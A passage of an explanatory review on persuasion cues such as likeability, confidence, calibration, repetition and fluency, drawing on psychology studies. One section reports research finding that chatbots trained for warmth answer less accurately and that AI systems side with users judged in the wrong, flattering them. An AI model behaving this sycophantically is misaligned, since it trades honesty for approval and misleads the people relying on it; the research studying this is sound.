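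Petty and colleagues describe an earlier study by Petty and Cacioppo that did not find the expected pattern. Attractive people advertised shampoo, and their looks mattered equally to involved and uninvolved readers. Petty and colleagues suggest that the models' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it only after seeing the result.

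All of these readers learned about the source on paper, from a short interview or a photograph. A voice or a face on video is harder to ignore, so a likeable speaker might well have more influence in those formats.

### Evidence across many studies

If likeable people persuade partly by seeming expert, research on credible sources is also relevant. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 data sets from studies that measured attitudes at least twice after a message. It excluded Chaiken's 1980 paper because that paper did not report enough statistics. On average, a credible source moved attitudes by 0.42 standard deviations more than a source without credibility. At the second measurement, about two weeks later on average, the difference was 0.23.

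The source's influence depended on what people already thought and knew. The immediate effect was largest (0.75) when they had no existing opinion and little or moderate knowledge of the subject, like someone asking a pharmacist about an unfamiliar drug. It was 0.46 when they had no opinion but knew a lot. Among people who already had an opinion, knowledge made no reliable difference (0.33 with less knowledge and 0.24 with more).

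Personal relevance did not have the immediate effect that Chaiken's theory would suggest. Among people without an opinion, credibility had an effect of 0.62 when the topic had little personal relevance and 0.73 when it had a lot. Among people with an opinion, the figures were 0.31 and 0.33. Neither difference was significant. Relevance seemed to make the effect last longer among people without an opinion, but only two data sets covered such people and a highly relevant topic. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, but they are still a reason not to generalise too confidently from the razor experiment.

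These studies measure how much likeability affects people's opinions about trimesters and razors, so they cannot show whether it helps people to tell true claims from false ones.

### Warm AI systems and the accuracy of their answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sound warmer and compared their answers with known facts. For the training, they took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, and trained the models further on the results. The rewriting instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), called for empathy, reassurance, informal language and an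 inclusive "we", with all facts kept unchanged.

The researchers then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that it does not work, whereas a warmer model might call it "an interesting response".

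The gap between warm and original models depended on what users wrote. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London". It was 11.9 points when they said they were sad, and only 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*.

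Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics as before the training, so it had not simply damaged them. When the researchers trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

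It is less clear which part of "warmth" caused the errors. The rewriting instructions included "acknowledging and validating their feelings", and a model trained to validate feelings may learn to validate beliefs too, so friendliness without validation might do less harm. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Their models also date from 2024, and developers could presumably train newer ones to be both friendly and accurate.

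These results give a rough idea of the validity of a warm tone. Suppose someone gets half of her answers from original models, which are right 80% of the time, and half from warm versions, which are right 72.6% of the time. Before considering tone, she should give an answer a 76% chance of being right. A warm tone should lower this to 73%. If it makes her more trusting, she is adjusting her estimate in the wrong direction, although the correct adjustment is small. The figures would differ for chatbots on the market, where a warmer product may also run on a better model.

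### Sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how accurate the models were, but not whether anyone believed them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both how AI systems respond when people describe their own behaviour and how people react to those responses. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

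The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one such case. Someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that it was not wrong and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which a forum had judged them to be wrong. They read either a sycophantic AI reply, which took their side, or a critical one, which agreed with the forum. The reply's style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Compared with the critical reply, the sycophantic reply made people feel about 62% more in the right and about 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives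 with a chatbot, and the sycophantic replies made them feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again.

The warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of sycophancy. Because style and content varied separately, this was a direct test of how much weight warmth carried as a cue. People were equally affected whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI system. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by sycophantic replies. As with Chaiken's likeable administrator, people may have been swayed by how credible the adviser seemed rather than how pleasant, although this evidence too is only correlational.

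Cheng and colleagues measured trust, preference and people's judgements of their own conduct, not factual belief. The forum's verdict provides a standard for judging conduct in the imagined disputes, but not in the real conflicts, where some participants may have been right. Each experiment also compared supportive replies with critical ones, so the difference combines any effect of flattery with any effect of criticism, just as Chaiken's comparison combined the effects of praise and insults.

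Together, the two papers suggest that a warm AI system may mislead people mainly because the training that makes it warm also makes it agree with them too easily. The tone itself may have little effect. But people judging a quarrel have strong feelings and plenty of information about it, so tone might matter more when they ask about an unfamiliar drug. Researchers could test this by showing people the same medical answers, half of them wrong, in warm and neutral versions, and measuring both how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and how inclined they are to believe the answers overall. Neither paper reports such a test.

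### Chatbots as companions

Companies can also make an AI system appealing by describing it as a friend. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 participants. Three groups watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, and a fourth saw no video. Those who watched the companion video were more inclined than the others to believe that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. But they trusted the models' answers less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 on a 7-point scale). So people can see an AI system as more human-like without finding it more reliable. Participants also reported their overall feelings towards language models, a measure fairly close to liking. Those who watched the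 machine video felt more positive than those who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48), but the paper reports no such gain for the companion video.

In a second experiment, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Chen and colleagues measured reliance as how often people's answers matched Theta's, which was 77% after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% without a video. These differences were not significant. The videos did not change Theta's replies, so the results apply to how people describe AI systems, not to a system that talks like a friend.

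The machine video did have one effect on reliance. It made people less likely to agree with Theta when its replies contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had watched the video agreed with 57% of these inconsistent replies, compared with 62% across all groups, but they accepted consistent replies about as often as everyone else.

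## Confident speakers and advisers

People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more than a hesitant one and is more likely to be right. Psychologists call this inference the *confidence heuristic*. A patient makes it when she believes a pharmacist because he answers without saying "probably" and so seems to know the drug.

Confidence is more closely connected to truth than likeability is, because a pharmacist who sounds sure is implying that he has good evidence. Whether the patient should believe him depends on how closely his confidence matches his knowledge.

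Speakers signal confidence through their words ("I'm pretty sure"), numbers ("about 75%"), voice and how quickly they answer. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by Kimble and Seidel (1991) in which people answered trivia questions faster when they were more confident, even without an audience.

### Two financial advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was overconfident. The other was reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that his stated confidence roughly matched how often he was right. When such an adviser gives each of many stocks a 70% chance of rising, about 70% of them rise.

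In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the two advisers always agreed on the direction, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, saying 80% where the moderate one said 65%. Both were right on 18 of 24 trials.

In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the second and third, the advisers' confidence also influenced how knowledgeable they seemed. In the third, it influenced how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made, although the true numbers were equal. These impressions were related to which adviser the students preferred. The confidence heuristic predicts this sequence, in which confidence makes advisers seem knowledgeable and seeming knowledgeable makes people more likely to accept them.

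Price and Stone raised another possible explanation for the preference: the students may have found the overconfident adviser's forecasts easier to tell apart. He could seem better in a simplified version of the task, where the moderate adviser always gives the direction he favours a 75% chance, the overconfident one always gives it 90%, and both are right on 18 of 24 stocks.

| | Says 75% | Says 90% |
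|---|---|---|
| Distance from the outcome when right (18 stocks) | 25 points | 10 points |
| Distance from the outcome when wrong (6 stocks) | 75 points | 90 points |
| Average distance | 37.5 points | 30 points |
| Average squared error (0 to 1) | 0.1875 | 0.21 |

The overconfident adviser is closer to the outcome on three stocks out of four, and his average distance is also smaller. He does worse only on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. Statisticians often prefer squared error because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, whereas average distance rewards them for exaggerating. A student who compared the advisers stock by stock could therefore prefer the overconfident one without assuming anything about his knowledge.

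Sah and colleagues add that the students did not have to make their own forecasts and apparently had no money at stake. The students may therefore have paid little attention to the advisers' records.

### Partners who want the same outcome

The confidence heuristic can also be a good rule. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to analyse how it works between two people who want the same outcome but have different information. The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes* summarises their proof that people will end up believing the right answers if they express confidence in proportion to how sure they are and are swayed in proportion to the confidence others express.

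A simple case shows why. Two friends reach a fork in the road, and at first either branch could equally well be the right one. One friend has evidence that makes her believe in the left branch with probability p. The other has separate evidence that makes him believe in the right branch with probability q. If both are well calibrated, their evidence together gives

odds that left is correct = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

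These odds are above 1 exactly when p is greater than q, so the friends should follow whoever is more confident. If she is 90% sure and he is 60% sure, the odds for the left branch are six to one, or 86%. But if he says "95%" when he is only 60% sure, the same calculation puts the left branch at 32%, and they probably go the wrong way. He has no reason to exaggerate, because he will be taking the same road.

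Pulford and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of students who could earn money by agreeing. In the first experiment, 28 pairs tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the suspect that the partner could not see. On most trials, one student had a good likeness and the other a poor one. The two talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

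The pairs agreed on the right face in 61% of these trials and on a wrong one in 32%. Students with a poor likeness chose the right face 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner, compared with 7% for people with a poor likeness who worked alone in a pilot study. The conversation may have slightly hurt the better-informed students, who chose the right face 66% of the time, compared with 73% for their counterparts in the pilot.

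The second experiment used a simpler task, in which 41 pairs of students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One student in each pair saw a version with a fairly clear answer, while the other saw a version in which the third shape was midway between the two. In a pilot study, people working alone chose correctly 90.5% of the time with the clear version and 53% of the time with the ambiguous one. At those rates, pairs who didn't talk would both have been right on about 48% of trials and disagreed on about another 48%. After talking, both students were right on 86% of trials and they disagreed on 6%.

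In the third experiment, some of the 39 pairs talked face to face and the rest typed messages from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues expected face-to-face pairs to do better because they could use expressions and tone of voice, but the better-informed student prevailed on about 85% of trials overall, with no significant difference between the two groups. Pulford and colleagues concluded that people convey confidence mainly through what they say, though with so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Sah and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2005 study by Van Swol and Sniezek, in which advisers and recipients met in person but written statements of confidence influenced the recipients more than anything else.

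Answering first was a useful signal of knowledge in both settings. The better-informed student was the first to suggest an answer on 73% of trials. Given the success rates from the pilot study, the first answer would be right about 80% of the time, and the other student's own best guess about 63% of the time. Going along with the first suggestion was therefore sensible.

Students who more often suggested an answer first prevailed more often, both when their evidence was strong (r = .40) and when it was weak (r = .43). Merely speaking first, for example to ask "So which one do you think?", was not significantly related to persuasion. Among students with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were more persuasive, as were those less open to new experience.

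These experiments show that knowledge spreads from the better-informed partner to the other, but they are weaker evidence that confidence causes this. Pulford and colleagues varied the students' evidence and let them talk freely, so the better-informed students may have persuaded their partners with details. In the first experiment, pairs compared ears, eyebrows and earrings at length. Students also rated their confidence only after talking, when agreement had probably made both partners more confident. In the third experiment, students who prevailed more often when they had strong evidence were also more confident, but their confidence may have been the result of prevailing rather than the cause.

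The shapes are a better test because there is little to say about them. One pair's whole conversation was "A?", "A" and "Yeah". Pulford and colleagues suggest that people rely more on confidence when they find it hard to give reasons, which would explain why discussion worked better for shapes than for faces. But the shapes were also easier to judge, and students chose between two shapes rather than among nine faces.

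### When overstatement costs nothing

The friends at the fork all suffer if they take a wrong turn. In an example from Pulford and colleagues, a used-car dealer makes money from a sale even if the car breaks down a month later. His confident promise that the car will last five more years should therefore impress a buyer much less.

How much a buyer can learn from the dealer's tone depends on what confident mistakes cost him. He gains by sounding sure whenever

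extra chance of a sale × profit > chance he is wrong × chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose that sounding sure raises a seller's chance of a sale by 30 percentage points and that each sale earns him £1,000. Sounding sure then earns him an extra £300 on average. Suppose also that half of his wrong confident promises are exposed, and that each exposure costs him £2,000 in lost business. His expected loss is £1,000 multiplied by the chance that he is wrong, so he gains by sounding sure only if he is more than 70% likely to be right, and buyers can then learn something from his tone.

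If only one wrong promise in twenty is discovered, his expected loss is at most £100. He gains by sounding sure about every car, so buyers can't learn anything about a car from his tone. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers are in a similar position, because they earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

Shared interests do not fully protect people from an adviser's misplaced confidence either. A pharmacist may want his patient to be well and still be surer than his knowledge justifies. His confidence then misleads her as much as deliberate deception would. She needs evidence of how often he is right when he sounds sure, as well as evidence of his motives.

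### Confident mistakes and lost trust

People do seem to use evidence of a speaker's accuracy when they have it. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) that Sah and colleagues describe, participants read the testimony of hypothetical eyewitnesses. When witnesses turned out to be wrong, those who had been confident lost much more credibility than those who had been unsure. Tenney and colleagues proposed that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. On this view, confidence persuades listeners only as long as they take it as a sign of accuracy.

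Their participants' reaction makes sense mathematically. Suppose a juror thinks it 80% likely that a witness is well calibrated and 20% likely that he is right only 60% of the time, however sure he sounds. When a calibrated witness says he is 95% sure, he is wrong 5% of the time, while the other kind is wrong 40% of the time. One such error should therefore lower the juror's belief that he is calibrated from 80% to 33%. If he had said he was 60% sure, both kinds of witness would be equally likely to be wrong, so the error should not change her belief.

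Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain the loss of trust differently. They argue that a confident speaker stakes his reputation on what he says, and that listeners believe him partly because his reputation will suffer if he is wrong. In their experiments, people were more likely to follow a confident adviser than an unconfident one who gave the same advice. When the advice proved wrong, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. People also lost more trust in an adviser they had followed for his confidence than in one they had followed for his competence. In the dealer's calculation, this loss of trust is the penalty for being exposed, and it restrains him only if buyers find out.

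Sah and colleagues examined what happens when finding out whether an adviser is accurate is easy, impossible or expensive. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They then received an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. They knew the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

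Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as the fraction of the distance that participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's:

persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |adviser's estimate − first estimate|

A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The value was 0.84 for advisers who had been right and 0.54 for those who had been wrong, while confidence made no significant difference. Participants also rated how competent, reliable and trustworthy their adviser was. Confident advisers received slightly higher credibility ratings than unsure ones when they had been accurate (4.00 compared with 3.67), but lower ratings when they had been inaccurate (2.23 compared with 2.84).

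In the second study, 377 people did a similar task with five photographs. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they were trying to earn. The table shows how far participants moved their estimates towards the adviser's.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Difference |
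|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Sah and colleagues found that confidence had a significant effect when feedback was expensive or unavailable, but not when it was free. This suggests that feedback weakens the effect of confidence, but they analysed the three conditions separately and did not directly test whether the effect differed between them.

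People who received no feedback acted reasonably, because an adviser who is 95% sure of a ten-pound range deserves more weight than one who is 30% sure, unless there is reason to think him badly calibrated. They were also somewhat cautious in their ratings, giving the confident, accurate adviser an average credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from people who could see his record. Yet they moved about as far towards his estimates as those people did (0.89 compared with 0.84), so people can express doubts about a confident adviser and still follow his advice.

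The clearest mistake was not checking the advice. When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. Out of five opportunities, people with an unsure adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident one 0.63 times. Confident advisers were therefore less likely to be found out, which gives the dealer a further reason to overstate. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unsure one, whereas buyers moved equally far towards both. However, people chose whether to buy, so buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

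Even with free feedback, people who saw their adviser get every estimate wrong still moved their own estimates about halfway towards his. They may have thought his advice was still useful because he had a better view of the person.

### Tracking calibration while doing something else

To judge an adviser's calibration, a listener has to remember how sure the adviser was about each claim, find out whether it was true, and compare the two. This takes more attention than noticing that the adviser sounds sure, so a busy listener might still treat confidence as a sign that the adviser is right but stop adjusting for the adviser's mistakes.

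Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, tested how adults and children aged five and six judge informants. Both groups considered how confident and how accurate an informant had been, but only the adults trusted informants less when their confidence was poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not match their accuracy. Adults became worse at using calibration when they had to do a second task while evaluating the informants. The researchers concluded that children and adults differ because using calibration is mentally demanding.

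This result bears on the common belief that busy people rely more on confidence. The second task made it harder for adults to use the information that would have corrected a misleading impression. An overconfident speaker could therefore keep more credibility with distracted listeners than with attentive ones, even if his tone affected distracted listeners no more at first. The heuristic-systematic model makes a similar prediction when a cue conflicts with clear content.

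However, a second task competes for attention throughout, while a deadline cuts thinking short. A hurried patient may still give the pharmacist her full attention for two minutes. Neither a second task nor a deadline would matter if she knew nothing about his record, because she would have no information to correct her judgement of him.

### Experts who admit doubt

In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (2010), Karmarkar and Tormala reported that non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, while experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. One of their experiments used a restaurant recommendation. They attributed the effect to readers' interest in unexpected combinations, such as a hesitant expert.

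Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated the restaurant experiment with a much larger sample of 1,018 people, and their results did not support this. Certainty made experts more persuasive, by 0.28 standard deviations. For non-experts, the effect was 0.10 and not significant. Expertise did not reliably change the effect of certainty, and the small difference ran opposite to the original finding. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, records this as the only replication of Karmarkar and Tormala's paper and classes it as failed. The original finding that experts persuade more when they are uncertain is therefore weak evidence against the confidence heuristic.

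The effect of certainty in the replication was also small. For experts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.52, so the true effect could be negligible or moderate.

Some listeners seem to distrust very high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappears when the situation is highly certain. This is sensible, since it is reasonable to be 95% sure about when the sun will rise but not about which of two evenly matched teams will win. Listeners who know how predictable something is can judge whether a confident adviser is claiming too much, even if they have never seen his record.

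Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, suggested that students who enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser, as were those who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. The difference may arise because people can enjoy thinking without stopping to question a first impression.

Researchers also need to separate an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. A weather forecaster who firmly says there is a 60% chance of rain sounds confident while giving uncertain advice, whereas one who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" sounds unconfident. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were not sure, but did not dislike advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that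 one outcome was more likely than another. When people had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's finding that students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities. But both of their advisers gave numbers, and the extreme one came closer to the outcome on most stocks, so the students may have preferred him because he seemed more accurate. If Gaertig and Simmons are right, the pharmacist could tell his patient firmly that about one person in fifty reacts badly to the combination, and she would think no less of his advice than if he had promised her the combination was safe.

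## Familiar phrasing, repetition and ease of reading

Wording can make a claim more believable without adding evidence for it. Suppose the pharmacist recommends a second medicine to protect the patient's stomach and adds "better safe than sorry". That is a *stock phrase*, a fixed expression the patient has known for years. If he says the medicine works within twenty minutes, and she saw the same claim in an advertisement last week, she is hearing a *repeated statement*. If the leaflet in the box uses short words and large type, it has high *processing fluency*, meaning it feels easy to read or understand.

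Familiar phrasing, repetition and ease of reading often occur together, because people find things easier to process when they have encountered them before. But a rhyme can be easy to read the first time, and a sentence full of chemical names can still be hard to read the fifth time. A researcher who compares a proverb with a plain paraphrase varies both familiarity and ease, and often imagery too.

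### Stock phrases

*Familiar Phrases as Peripheral Persuasion Cues* (Howard, 1997) reports three experiments comparing familiar phrases with literal ones that meant the same, such as "don't put all your eggs in one basket" and "don't risk everything on a single venture". The familiar phrases produced more favourable attitudes among people who had little involvement in the topic, were distracted from the message, or did not much enjoy thinking. They had no such advantage among people who were highly involved or who enjoyed thinking.

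Howard concluded that familiar phrases act as peripheral cues, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process theory could explain the results equally well. The proverb about not putting all one's eggs in one basket is a short argument for spreading risk, and a distracted listener may find it easier to take in than the literal paraphrase. The proverb also contains a vivid image that the paraphrase lacks. Because Howard measured attitudes, his results do not show that stock phrases make factual claims seem true.

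McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, describe a 1998 study by McGlone and Necker in which American students judged "Opposites attract" to be a more accurate account of how people choose companions than unfamiliar sentences with the same meaning. But "Birds of a feather flock together" is also a well-known saying, with the opposite meaning, so familiarity doesn't help a reader choose between the two views.

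Stock phrases can also put people off. Haas (2016), in *Are Proverbs Cliché?*, uses the elaboration likelihood model to argue that a listener may accept a proverb as a useful argument, accept it because of some cue to its truth, or reject it as a cliché because it is so common. Her analysis is theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that more familiar phrases are always more persuasive. For example, a patient who asks about a drug interaction and hears "better safe than sorry" may suspect that the pharmacist doesn't know the answer.

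### Rhyme and easily read text

To separate the effect of pleasing wording from that of familiarity, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming sayings that people did not recognise, such as "Woes unite foes". They made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one rhyming word with a synonym, as in "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten sayings in the original form and twenty in an altered form, and rated how accurately each one described human behaviour on a scale from 1 to 9.

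The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When the researchers asked afterwards whether rhyming sayings describe behaviour more accurately than others, all 60 students said no. So the students were apparently using a cue they would have rejected if they had noticed it.

Psychologists often explain this result by fluency, but the students rated the rhyming sayings as no easier to understand (7.06, compared with 6.83 and 7.11). McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed instead that people treat beauty as a sign of truth, and named this rule after Keats's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". The fluency explanation could still be right, because a reader can understand two sentences equally well but read one more smoothly, and comprehensibility ratings would not measure that difference.

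Some of the altered sayings are also clumsy. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", and "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", which arguably makes a different claim. Twenty people in a pilot study saw no difference in meaning between the versions, but part of the effect may still come from the awkward wording of the altered sayings rather than from rhyme.

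The same researchers found the advantage again in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), although it shrank when they cautioned readers beforehand. Filkuková and Klempe (2013) found that people judged rhyming advertising slogans more persuasive and trustworthy than similar slogans without rhyme. Mirrored word order may have a similar effect. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that people judged expressions such as "all for one, one for all" to be more accurate than paraphrases that broke the pattern.

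How a statement looks or sounds can also make it easier to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements about where cities are located, printed in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true. Print colour is a cleaner test than rhyme because changing it leaves the wording the same. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on such influences, including how familiar a speaker's accent is.

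### The illusory truth effect

People tend to judge repeated statements as true more often than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977, in an experiment described in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009). Participants judged statements whose truth they were unlikely to know. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and others were false ("The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947", when the correct year is 1949). At a later session, they saw some of the same statements among new ones and rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, whether they were true or false.

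Dechêne and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, combined 51 studies of how repetition affects judgements of truth. On average, people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. Ratings of the same statement rose by less than this between its first and second appearance. This may be because a familiar statement seems easier to take in when unfamiliar ones surround it.

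Repeating a claim exactly increases belief the most, but repeating part of it can also help. Moons and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Begg, Armour and Kerr in which people were more inclined to believe that the Statue of Liberty's right arm is 42 feet long if they had already seen the words "Statue of Liberty" on their own. A company could therefore make its claims slightly more believable just by making its name better known.

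Warning people that a statement is false does not fully prevent it from seeming truer when they hear it again. In a 1992 study by Begg, Anas and Farinacci, participants heard statements from a woman who always told the truth and a man who always lied. They later believed the man's statements less than the woman's when they remembered who had said them, but on average they still rated his statements as truer than ones they had never heard.

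Begg and Armour (1991) used a method called process dissociation to separate memory from familiarity. They introduced some statements with "It is well-known that" and others with "Few people believe that". Let R be the chance that a person remembers the introduction and answers accordingly, and F the chance that she calls the statement true because it is familiar when she does not remember. Then

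P("true" | "It is well-known that") = R + (1 − R) × F

P("true" | "Few people believe that") = (1 − R) × F

Subtracting the second line from the first gives R. In an invented example, people call 70% of the "well-known" statements true, 40% of the "few people believe" ones and 35% of new ones. R is then 0.30, and F is 0.40/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.57. When people have forgotten how a statement was introduced, they accept it 57% of the time, compared with 35% for new statements. The method assumes that memory and familiarity work independently, which may not hold for statements that are both especially memorable and especially familiar.

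Knowledge does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed students false statements such as "A sari is the name of the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots". Repetition made such statements seem truer even to students who later showed on a test that they knew the correct answer.

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on ease only if the search fails. In the other, they sometimes accept a statement because it feels easy and never search. Let K be the chance that a search finds the right answer, E the chance of relying on ease, and G the chance of guessing "true". The probability of accepting a false statement is then

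knowledge first: (1 − K) × [E + (1 − E) × G]

ease first: E + (1 − E) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose people know the answer 80% of the time (K = 0.8), guess "true" half the time when they have nothing else to go on (G = 0.5), and repetition raises the chance that they rely on ease from 10% to 20% (E = 0.1 to 0.2). If they search their knowledge first, repetition raises the share of false statements they accept from 11% to 12%. If ease can prevent the search, the share rises from 19% to 28%. The ease-first model fitted the students' answers better. Under both models, though, people in this example reject most of the statements they know to be false, so repetition can make them use their knowledge less often but doesn't stop them from using it.

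### Felt ease and links in memory

The usual explanation of the illusory truth effect is the fluency account. Reading a statement leaves a trace in memory, which makes the statement quicker to process the next time. The reader notices that the statement is easy to process but not why, and takes the ease as a sign that it is true. This explains why the colour of the print, which also affects how easy a statement is to read, can have a similar effect to repetition.

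Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that the parts of a statement, such as "lithium", "lightest" and "metals", refer to things stored in the reader's memory. On their theory, she judges the statement by how many of these references she finds and how well they fit together. Reading the statement once links the references, so they already fit together when she reads it again. These links make the statement feel truer and also make it easier to process. In their experiments, both the number of references and their coherence affected judgements, and people were also more likely to believe a new statement if it shared references with statements they had already seen.

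The Statue of Liberty result fits both explanations, since seeing the name first makes it easier to read and also brings related memories to mind. Contradictions are more informative because the two explanations predict opposite effects. Suppose a reader sees "Aluminium is the lightest of all metals" and later "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". A simple fluency account predicts that she will be more inclined to believe the claim about lithium because most of its words are now easier to read, whereas the referential theory predicts that she will be less inclined to believe it because "lightest" and "metals" now remind her of aluminium.

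Garcia-Marques, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Hearing a statement now and believing the opposite later*, found that people judged statements contradicting earlier ones to be less true than new statements in the same session, but truer than new statements a week later. By then, they had perhaps forgotten what the original statement claimed, while its words still felt familiar. The referential theory can also explain this, but only with the added assumption that the link to "aluminium" fades sooner than the other kinds of link.

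Answer times offer another way to compare the accounts. A *diffusion model* treats a judgement as a running total of noisy evidence that moves up towards "true" or down towards "false" until it reaches one of two boundaries. The average speed and direction of this movement is the drift, v, and a is the distance between the boundaries. If the total starts halfway between them and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

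odds of answering "true" = e^(v × a)

When a is 2, a reader who has no evidence either way (v = 0) answers "true" half the time. If repetition raises v to 0.2, the odds become about 1.49 to one, and she answers "true" 60% of the time. Repetition could also produce that 60% by starting the total 60% of the way up, without changing the drift. But then she would favour "true" mainly in her fastest answers and not in her slowest, whereas a change in drift would affect fast and slow answers equally.

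The fluency account and the referential theory both predict a change in drift, so such a change alone can't show which is right. Diffusion models also estimate the time people spend reading the statement and pressing a key. If the fluency account is right, the statements that repetition makes quickest to read should also gain the most drift. If the referential theory is right, coherence should change the drift even among statements that take equally long to read. A fair test would therefore have to vary coherence and ease of reading separately.

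### Where people think the ease comes from

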